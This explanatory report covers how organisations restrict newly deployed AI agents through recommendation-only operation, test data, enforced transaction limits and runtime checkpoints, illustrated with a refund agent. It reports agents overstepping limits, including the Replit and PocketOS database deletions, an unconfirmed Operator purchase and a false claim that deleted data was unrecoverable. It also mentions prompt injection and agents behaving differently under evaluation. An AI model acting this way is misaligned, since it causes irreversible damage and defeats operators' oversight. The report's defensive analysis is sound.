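# Recommendation-only operation, synthetic-data testing and reduced transaction limits for newly deployed AI agents

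## Why a new AI agent is restricted at first

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents, write code and sometimes pay out money. An organisation deploying a new agent has test results and perhaps a supplier's assurances, but it does not yet know how often the agent will make errors with the organisation's customers and records, or how serious those errors will be. Many organisations therefore start the agent in a restricted mode, which temporarily gives it less authority than they intend it to have later.

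New agents are restricted in three main ways. In recommendation-only operation, the agent proposes actions, and a person decides which to carry out. In synthetic-data testing, the agent works on invented records that resemble real ones, so its mistakes don't affect real customers or accounts. Under a reduced transaction limit, the agent acts on real cases without waiting for a person, but it can commit only a small amount.

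### An agent at work

An agent differs from a simple chatbot because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the loop as planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the tools available, observing the outcome, and repeating. The AI model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. The report does not count a system without the loop as an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment.

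In this example with invented figures, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, then pays or refuses the refund. Refunds under $100 average $40, and the largest legitimate refund is $2,000. The agent receives 1,000 requests a day and wrongly grants 1% of them, or ten a day, but the retailer does not know this error rate at first.

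### Why nobody knows the error rate on the first day

A traditional refund program applies fixed rules, so identical requests get identical answers. But an AI agent can take different actions in response to identical prompts, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote and published in May 2026. The model's output is partly random, the surrounding text it receives varies, and the environment changes between requests.

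*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that, over ten attempts at each task, an agent operating a computer succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On roughly 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A buyer who had watched one successful demonstration could not have told whether the agent would complete that task every time or only sometimes.

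Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found a similar weakness across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, and outcomes varied even though they turned off the randomness in word choice where a model allowed it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the score measures repeatability rather than skill. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. This is a problem for a refund agent, because customers word the same complaint differently.

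Better models have already reduced the problem somewhat and may reduce it further. The most recent models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke rules much less often than older ones. But over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only moderately on a simulated customer-service test and hardly at all on a test of general assistant tasks, while accuracy rose faster. The customer-service results are good evidence that a capable agent can be erratic. However, they come from only 26 tasks and one way of connecting models to tools, so they are a poor guide to the error rate of any particular retailer's agent.

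A trial can also miss rare problems. Suppose the refund agent mishandles gifts that were bought with a voucher and returned from abroad, and that one request in 5,000 is of this kind. A trial of 500 requests would miss the problem about nine times in ten, but at 1,000 requests a day it would come up about every five days. Some failures are even harder to foresee because an agent can chain its tools together in a sequence that its designers never considered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that such unpredictability makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment. According to Reid and colleagues, researchers do not agree on how to gauge the frequency of many single-agent failures.

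Testing helps, but it takes place under fixed conditions. A live business changes its database, its returns policy and the format of its order records, and any of these changes may cause an agent that did well the month before to fail. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both had looked capable in internal assessments. The test itself may also be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, including mistakes in the answer key, so only 26 tasks remained. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, a possibility that the six agencies raise more than once, so a clean test record may not show how an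 agent will behave in live use.

### Four parts of risk

The case for restricting a new AI agent depends on how often it errs, how much harm each error does, how long errors go unnoticed, and whether anyone can undo them.

The classical definition of risk combines how often a failure happens with how much harm it does. Rabanser and colleagues apply this definition in their safety score, which multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, weighted 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is convenient, but it can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.01, though few retailers would find them equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety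 from their overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that averaging hides rare disasters.

The refund agent's mistakes can cost very different amounts at the same error rate. It makes ten wrongful refunds a day. If all ten are for less than $100, at the average of $40, the retailer loses $400 a day. If all ten are for $2,000, it loses $20,000, fifty times as much. This kind of error is plausible, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the simulated customer service, although severe violations of any kind were rare.

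The loss grows each day the fault goes undetected. Over two weeks, a retailer losing $400 a day loses $5,600, and one losing $20,000 a day loses $280,000. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which make a failure less likely, from recovery controls, which detect a failure already under way and limit its consequences. An organisation that has not yet seen an agent's errors cannot prevent them, so it has even more reason to invest in detecting them.

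How much of a loss can be recovered depends on how reversible the agent's action is. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, counts reversibility among the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the scope of the agent's actions and its level of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent's changes to stored source code, which programmers can roll back, with commands it has executed in an industrial chemical process, which nobody can recall. Refunds fall between these extremes. The retailer can quickly cancel unspent store credit and may be able to reverse a card payment, but it will probably never recover the money if a fraudster has emptied the account.

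The restricted modes reduce different parts of this risk. Recommendation-only operation mainly reduces how often errors take effect. The agent makes as many errors as before, but a wrong refund now goes through only if a person also approves it. Synthetic-data testing removes almost all the harm from each error during testing and lets developers fix faults before the agent deals with real customers. A reduced transaction limit doesn't change the error rate, but it reduces the loss from each error, and if it also covers the day's total, it caps the losses that can build up before anyone notices. None of these modes makes a mistaken payment easier to recover. Each is also only as effective as its enforcement, and a limit written in the agent's instructions is a weaker safeguard than one built into the payment system.

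### What an agent can do and what it may do

Employers often restrict capable people. A new manager may be able to judge a $50,000 purchase and still need a second signature for it. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil make the same distinction between ability and permission for agents, and rate each system on two scales.

The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation independently. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5:

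| Level | What the organisation permits |
|---|---|
| A1 | The agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it |
| A2 | The agent recommends, and people carry out every action |
| A3 | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| A4 | The agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves individual steps |
| A5 | The agent makes operational decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

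Reviewers first establish what the system can do, which sets the highest level of permission it could receive. They then choose a level at or below that limit by judging whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible damage, how reversible the actions are and who will be accountable for them. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application goes back for redesign.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, but they define their five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, the same model with the same tools receives the same request at every level, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises what the user finds. At level 3, the agent plans and does the research and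 consults the user for preferences and corrections. At level 5, the user watches and can do little except trigger an emergency shutdown.

The same number means different things on the two scales. An agent at Zheng and colleagues' A2 takes no action, while an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 2 works on its own tasks alongside the user. A buyer can therefore learn little from "level 2" in a supplier's brochure without knowing which scale it refers to.

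A transaction limit is hard to place on either scale. A refund agent with a $100 limit may pay customers without asking anyone, which puts it fairly high on both, even though the sums are small. Another distinction from Feng and colleagues is more useful here. They use "autonomy" for how far an agent operates without user involvement, and "agency" for its capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends heavily on its tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. A transaction limit mostly lowers agency and leaves autonomy unchanged, while recommendation-only operation lowers both.

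### Temporary and permanent restrictions

The six agencies make the case for starting low in a passage of their guidance headed "Progressive deployment". An agent's risk varies with its permissions and the actions open to it, they reason, and a progressive approach limits the initial risk until operators and users know the agent better and understand its limitations. They make three recommendations:

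- Deploy in phases, with access and autonomy increasing step by step. Where necessary, narrow the range of possible actions, for example with restricted APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) or a sandbox (an isolated environment).
- Increase the agent's independence in increments, while people keep both oversight and understanding of it.
- Evaluate continuously, to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to take autonomy and access away again after failures.

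The stated reason for restricting a new agent is that its operators don't yet know how reliable it is. They can learn this even if the agent doesn't improve. At the start, the retailer had to allow for one wrongful refund a day or a hundred. In its third month the refund agent may be just as error-prone, but by then the retailer may have learned that the error rate is about 1 in 100 and can decide whether ten wrongful refunds a day is acceptable. The passage doesn't specify a number of cases, a period or an acceptable error rate, so each operator has to set its own criteria for granting more authority.

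Other restrictions have no planned end. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This advice depends on the kind of task, whatever the agent's record. Combined with the advice on progressive deployment, it implies that an agent should gain authority step by step only within low-risk work. The agencies also ask for controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier activities on its own. Whether a refund counts as low-risk is a matter of judgement, since a $40 refund plausibly does but a $2,000 one is more doubtful. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, includes a temporary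 restriction that limits agents' contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that they can interact safely.

Two systems that Zheng and colleagues describe show both kinds in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It has capability C4, but the company runs it at A3 because filling in missing data unsupervised can corrupt the systems that depend on it. The company could also run it at A2 and move it up as its tools for reversing mistakes mature, or back down if conditions change. The other system helps engineers work through some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has capability C3 but may only advise, because there is no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The restriction applies only to irreversible decisions, and Zheng and colleagues allow that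 bounded, reversible tasks may move up to A3 once automatic checks are good enough. They leave the evaluation of the framework across more applications to future work, so the two cases show that a company can run agents below their capability, but not how much loss this avoids.

The retailer could likewise make a $100 refund limit temporary and permanently require a person to approve any refund close to $2,000. If nobody revisits the $100 limit, the retailer keeps paying staff to do work that the agent could do. If it drops the approval requirement after a good month of small refunds, it is relying on evidence that includes no large refunds.

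## Instructions, permissions and where a limit is enforced

An organisation can impose a restricted mode in two ways. It can write the restriction into the agent's instructions, the text that sets out the AI model's job, and rely on the model to comply. Or it can use an enforced limit, where a system that is outside the model and that the agent cannot change refuses any action that breaks the restriction. For example, an organisation could instruct the agent never to refund more than $100, or it could set the payment service to reject every refund above $100. The two may look identical in a demonstration, because the model will usually follow a clear instruction, but only the enforced limit stops a larger refund if the model doesn't comply.

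### One refund under each arrangement

Suppose the retailer has set a $100 limit for the refund agent's first month, and a customer asks for $450 back on a leaking coffee machine.

Under the first arrangement, the limit exists only as an instruction. The harness combines the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the order record into one text and sends it to the model. The model should pass the case to a member of staff, but instead it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text requesting a $450 refund on that order. The harness forwards the call to the payment service with the retailer's credentials. The payment service confirms that the credentials are valid and that the order exists, then issues the money and logs an ordinary $450 refund. Nobody learns that the agent broke the limit unless someone later compares the log with the agent's instructions.

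Under the second arrangement, the model may make the same mistake, but before any money moves, the payment service compares the $450 with a ceiling in its own settings and rejects the refund. It logs the attempt and returns an error, which the harness passes to the model. The agent may then refer the case to staff or try five refunds of $90. Each of these would pass a check on single payments, so the payment service also needs to count what it has already refunded on the order.

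The model may misread the limit as $100 per item. In a long exchange, the instruction is a small part of the text and may lose its influence on the output. The customer may also claim that the shop raised the limit to $500 last week. The model receives this claim in the same input as the retailer's rule and has to determine which one applies. Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. The customer's message cannot influence the payment service, which only compares two numbers and never processes the message.

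A better model should break the instruction less often, but the worst case stays the same. If the payment service accepts refunds of up to $2,000, the retailer can lose $2,000 on a single refund, even if the instructions set a lower limit.

Instructions are still useful for the many rules that call for judgement, such as refusing a claim when the photograph shows a different kettle, because a payment service cannot apply them. The six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as well as constraints that agents cannot override. The retailer could sensibly put the $100 limit in both the agent's instructions and the payment service. The agent would then send most large claims to staff, and the payment service would stop the rest.

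### The Replit deletion

In a well-known case from July 2025, an instruction failed to stop Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for its users, from deleting a live database. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The database it then deleted held 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles.

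The freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. SaaStr also says the agent had direct access to live data during development work. Both SaaStr and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* report that Replit was using one database for preview, testing and production, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. So when some of the agent's queries returned no results and it ran destructive commands, the database executed them.

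The agent then wrote that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it. According to heise online, he later pointed out that the app was a demonstration, although the deleted data were real and he had lost about 100 hours of work. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, attributed its actions to panic. That explanation deserves little weight, because a model asked about an earlier action generates new text, which may not describe what caused the action. The shared database is much better evidence of the cause, and Replit's response addressed it directly.

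Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and promised a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

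Replit released its planning mode on 5 September 2025. *Plan Mode* (Replit, 2025) describes how a user could discuss a project and receive a list of tasks without the agent changing code or data. Clicking "Start building" approved the list and switched the agent to a mode that carried out the tasks. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since it restrained the agent only while the user stayed in planning mode. By November 2026 Replit was describing planning "without a separate mode" and advising users to tell the agent explicitly if they wanted a plan without implementation. On that description, the ban on changing anything while planning is once again an instruction. The ban on modifying the live database, which is the limit that would have prevented the July deletion, is still enforced.

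### Where a limit can be enforced

Credentials are often the simplest place to start. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to show what it may do. If the refund agent's credential gives it read-only access to the order database, the database rejects any attempt to change a record. For recommendation-only operation, the retailer can give the agent this credential and none for the payment service. The agent can then look up the order and draft a recommendation, but it cannot pay the refund. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own identity and keys, with only the permissions its tasks require, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. With separate keys, the retailer can also tell from the payment log which refunds the agent made and which the refunds desk made.

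A separate test database lets the agent write freely, but only to records nobody depends on. The separation has to cover everything the agent can reach. A refund agent that works on invented orders but still holds the live payment key could send real money. Some test environments have also turned out to be connected to the internet when their operators thought they were isolated.

Permissions on a database or payment service are usually coarse. They determine whether the agent may issue refunds, but not which ones. To control individual refunds, the retailer needs a checkpoint, a program between the agent and the payment service that inspects each proposed action and applies rules about the amount, the recipient or the age of the order. The six agencies call for a central policy decision on each action. Checking permissions only when the agent starts up is a poor substitute, because the agent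 may keep acting on an outdated "allow" decision.

The retailer can also enforce a limit outside its own systems. It could pay the agent's refunds from a separate account and ask the bank to decline any payment above $100, or all payments once the day's total reaches a set amount. This limit holds even if the retailer misconfigures its own software or the agent gains control of it. But the bank knows little about why a payment is made, so it can't distinguish a deserved $40 refund from a mistaken one.

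A bank can apply such a ceiling only if it can tell that an agent is acting. If a customer gives an agent the login details for an account, the bank sees the customer's own login and allows whatever the customer may do. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), warned consumers against this in November 2026 because safeguards were still too weak. MAS is developing a common protocol that would let banks verify an agent and establish what it may do and the limits of its access, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026).

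### Singapore's runtime checks

MAS had already helped to design a checkpoint in detail. On 3 July 2026, it published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial institutions and financial technology companies. "Runtime" means when a program is in use, rather than being designed or tested. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set out what supervisors expect of firms. The framework also does not anticipate future guidance, and firms may adapt or ignore it.

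SAFR is meant for agents that act by themselves, for instance by initiating payments or settling insurance claims. Before each action, the agent's proposal goes into a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* (2026), four components then handle the record:

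- **Agent identity** ties the proposal to a registered agent, and the other checks begin only after this one succeeds.
- **The controls repository** is the institution's rulebook, which draws on company policy, regulation, product rules and the customer's own mandate.
- **The disposition engine** compares the proposal with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
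- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that allows additions but no deletions, and that reveals tampering.

"Escalate" sends the proposal to a person. "Observe", according to Fintech News Singapore, allows the action to proceed but flags it for monitoring, so it prevents nothing by itself. The retailer could use this scheme for refunds. The checkpoint would automatically allow a $40 refund on a recent order, send a $450 refund to staff, and deny a request from an agent missing from the register. It might allow a third small refund to the same customer in a month and flag it for later review.

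An institution can install these checks in two ways. With native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each proposed action. With a gateway, a separate program intercepts the calls that an existing agent sends to other systems. If the payment service accepts calls without a record, native integration relies on the agent to declare its actions, which a faulty agent might not do. A gateway doesn't rely on the agent for this, but it can only stop calls that pass through it.

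Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore, in areas such as payments and wealth management. Large firms can evidently fit the design to their work, but the list doesn't show how many wrong actions the checks stop. A checkpoint also tests only whether an action is within the agent's authority, not whether the action is right. If all ten of the refund agent's daily mistakes are for less than $100 and break no other rule, all ten will pass.

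### How enforced limits fail

In April 2026 an agent deleted another live database, and this time the main weakness was a credential. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It did this with a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database and Railway's backups of it, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, left PocketOS with a copy three months old. The next morning,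 rental firms had no record of the bookings of customers at their counters.

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule the agent later quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of source code. Read literally, the rule would not cover deleting a storage volume. Rule writers can easily leave such gaps because nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

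In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion as it would for any authenticated request. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. Crane complains that Railway offered no token with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious and steered users towards too much access. By both accounts, the token gave far more access than its purpose required.

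When people deleted a volume through Railway's website, the route they normally use, they had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot go rogue through it. The fixed set does limit what an agent can do through that connection, but it offers no protection if a powerful token for the older API is still in a file.

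A new feature can open a way around limits that an organisation has already set. In February 2026 Replit (2026) announced an integration with the Indian payment company Razorpay that lets users handle refunds directly through the agent. The agent could now send out money even though it can't modify the live database, so that restriction might give users a false sense of safety. According to Replit's documentation, an app's stored secrets may also include connection details for other databases. The ban on modifying the live database that Replit manages would not necessarily protect those.

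A limit can still fail if it is set wrongly. Whoever enters the $100 ceiling may type $1,000 or apply it to the wrong account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated list of permitted actions can give an agent unintended access. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds another company's scheduling tool without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent continues to rely on old authorisation decisions, and because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. The software that enforces a restriction may also have faults. Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged, in December 2025, a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

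The retailer can find some of these faults before the agent starts serving customers. A member of staff can log in with the agent's credentials and attempt a $101 refund, then five refunds of $90 on one order, then a refund through every other system that can move money. Another can search the files the agent can access for keys and tokens. They should repeat these tests whenever someone connects a new tool, since the results cover only the connections that existed at the time.

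## Recommendation-only operation

In recommendation-only operation, an agent proposes actions and a person decides whether to carry out each one. A retailer can enforce part of this by withholding payment credentials from the agent, but no software can make a refunds clerk think about a recommendation before acting on it.

Approval before action, shadow mode and read-only access resemble recommendation-only operation. The refund agent does not pay on its own authority in any of these arrangements, but they differ in who decides, who carries out the decision and whether the agent's output can affect the customer.

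### One kettle, four arrangements

Suppose a customer requests a refund for a broken $40 kettle. In recommendation-only operation, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the photograph against the returns policy and sends the refunds desk a note proposing a $40 refund. A clerk reads the note and enters the refund. If the clerk disagrees or doesn't act on the note, the customer isn't refunded.

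Under approval before action, the agent prepares the refund and sends it to the payment service once the clerk clicks "Approve". This is faster, but the agent now needs a credential that can move money, and the retailer depends on a check that holds the payment until the clerk approves it. If the system is carelessly designed, the agent could request $400 after the clerk approves $40, or repeat the payment after an error message. The payment service should therefore tie each approval to a single payment of a stated amount.

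In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that customers could place trades through prompts but had to approve them before they were executed, and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

In shadow mode, the clerk handles the kettle without seeing the agent's output. The retailer stores that output and later compares it with the clerk's decision, so the agent doesn't affect how the customer is treated. If a manager starts showing clerks the output "for information", the agent is no longer in shadow mode, because its output can influence their decisions.

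Read-only access limits what an agent can do with data in a system, but it doesn't determine who makes decisions. A refund agent in recommendation-only operation or shadow mode will normally have read-only access to the order database. But an agent with read-only access to one system may be able to act in another. Meta's personal agent Muse, as Hong describes it, can view a user's balances, transactions and investments through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Meta also offers Muse as an agent that sends emails and books travel.

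| Arrangement | Who decides on the refund | Who carries it out | Can the agent's output affect the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only operation | A clerk who has seen the agent's proposal | The clerk | Yes, by influencing the clerk |
| Approval before action | A clerk who has seen the prepared refund | The agent, once the clerk agrees | Yes, by influencing the clerk and through the payment it makes |
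| Shadow mode | A clerk who has not seen the agent's output | The clerk | No |
| Read-only access | The permission leaves this open | Anyone but the agent, in the system concerned | It depends on who receives the output |

### What the mode removes

Under recommendation-only operation, the agent can't execute actions itself, so it can't do damage at the speed and volume that software otherwise could. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did so in nine seconds. A person who has to carry out each action works far more slowly, which gives others time to notice that something is wrong.

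Suppose a retailer has seven clerks, and each takes three minutes to read a recommendation and enter the refund. The agent misreads a new returns policy and proposes a refund for every request in a long queue. An agent that could issue payments itself might refund them all in ten minutes. If it can only make recommendations, the clerks would pay about 23 refunds in that time, even if none of them noticed anything odd, and the retailer could still stop the rest.

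A person also uses screens designed for people, which often have safeguards that a program can bypass, such as the 48-hour delay on Railway's website. If an attacker plants instructions in a customer's message, a clerk still has to approve the resulting recommendation before any money moves.

The drawback of recommendation-only operation is the staff time it requires. At three minutes each, 1,000 requests a day take 50 hours, so the retailer needs seven clerks. If a clerk working alone would need six minutes per request, the agent saves half the work. It would save nearly all of it if it could pay refunds itself, so the retailer always has a reason to end the restriction or hurry the clerks.

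### What the mode leaves

The agent still influences the person who decides. It still wrongly recommends ten refunds a day, and if clerks catch six of them, the other four cost $160 at an average of $40 per refund. Recommendation-only operation doesn't guarantee that clerks will catch any. A recommendation can also cause an error, when a clerk who would have refused the claim unaided pays it after reading the agent's confident note in its favour.

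Clerks also depend on the agent for their facts. If the agent's note describes a cracked kettle but leaves out that the customer has claimed for three kettles this year, even a careful clerk will approve the refund. Wrong refusals are even harder for the retailer to spot, because no money leaves the account and the only sign may be a customer who complains or shops elsewhere.

Recommendation-only operation also leaves the agent's access to confidential data unchanged. The agent has to read names, addresses, order histories and perhaps photographs taken inside people's homes to write a useful note. This all goes into the model's input, often on another company's servers. The agent may put one customer's details into a note about another, and a hurried clerk may paste them into a reply. If the agent can also open web pages, planted instructions could lead it to request a web address containing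 customer data, which would send the data to whoever runs the site. Removing the payment credential prevents none of this, so the retailer has to separately limit which records the agent can read and where it can send information.

Finally, some messages have effects of their own. When the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, it has made a promise on the retailer's behalf, even though it hasn't used the payment service.

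### Where the definition is hard to apply

Some retailers might connect the agent to a second program that pays every refund the agent marks "recommended". This is autonomous operation in two steps, because no person decides on the refund, even though the agent holds no payment credential and outputs only text. The same is true if the second program is another AI agent that reviews the recommendation, since the definition requires a person. A program that waits an hour and then pays unless a clerk objects is closer to recommendation-only operation, because a clerk can stop the payment. But the refund still goes out if the clerk is busy or absent, whereas in recommendation-only operation it would not. To classify such a system, the retailer can trace the path from the agent's output to the payment and check whether refunds would still be paid if no clerk were working.

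Another agent is in recommendation-only operation for payments but may send emails on its own. Whether that is safe depends on who receives the emails. An email to the warehouse could release a $2,000 replacement, and one to the accounts department could lead a colleague to pay a refund, believing that the refunds desk had already checked it. The retailer can guard against this by having the agent save its emails as drafts for a clerk to send. If it lets the agent send them itself, it should describe the restriction as covering payments only, so that nobody assumes a person has read the emails.

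An agent that only ranks cases can still decide some of them. Suppose it orders each day's 1,000 requests by how likely they are to deserve a refund, and the clerks, now short-staffed, work down from the top and finish 900. The remaining 100 stay in the queue, and the next morning's stronger claims go ahead of them. Roughly the lowest tenth never reach a clerk, so those customers are in effect refused without any person deciding to refuse them. The clerks may see only good decisions in the cases they handle. The retailer can prevent this by moving any request older than, say, three days to the front, whatever its rank. The ranking then only delays requests, which is a smaller and more visible effect.

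### A chatbot that only informs: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Even a chatbot that only answers questions and cannot change anything in other systems can cost its owner money, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline accepted no such requests after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and, five days later, another for the return flight, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline did not pay, although a representative admitted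 in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and it failed to meet that duty by not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

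Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot part of the website, and Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

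He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada owed $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low, because the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88. The tribunal made one $10 error in adding up the two tickets and another in working out one of the reduced fares.

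The sum is small, and the decision has little legal authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision but still describes the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a law discussion list, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but expected many similar cases. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not file the relevant ones, so a company that produced clear terms might do better.

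In the Air Canada case, staff already controlled refunds and applied the airline's policy as written. A rule that only staff may approve refunds would have changed nothing, because Moffatt lost money earlier, when he relied on the chatbot's answer to buy tickets. He made that decision himself, but he was a customer with no reason to doubt the answer. Recommendation-only operation protects people only if the person who decides acts for the organisation and can check the advice.

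By this standard, a refund agent that writes directly to customers is not in recommendation-only operation, even if clerks make every payment. If it wrongly promises $40 refunds to ten customers a day, and they hold the retailer to those promises, the retailer loses $400 a day, just as it would if the agent made the payments itself. A ceiling in the payment service doesn't stop the agent from promising a customer $2,000.

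### The banks' restrictions on outside agents

Air Canada had chosen its own chatbot, but in October 2026 several large American banks had to deal with agents that other companies had built and that customers were using to access their accounts. A bank can't test such an agent, rewrite its instructions or change its tools. It can only control what comes through its own systems, so the banks let the agents view accounts but not act on them.

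JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank would block outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Citigroup does not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America announced on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. The customer would give that approval before the agent could move the money.

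Agents may still see account information that a customer agrees to share. JPMorgan supports such sharing through open banking providers, companies that receive customers' data from banks over dedicated connections, and Citigroup permits limited read-only access through some of them. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that such authorised connections can read balances at these banks. An agent can therefore tell a customer that their savings are earning too little, but the customer has to move the money.

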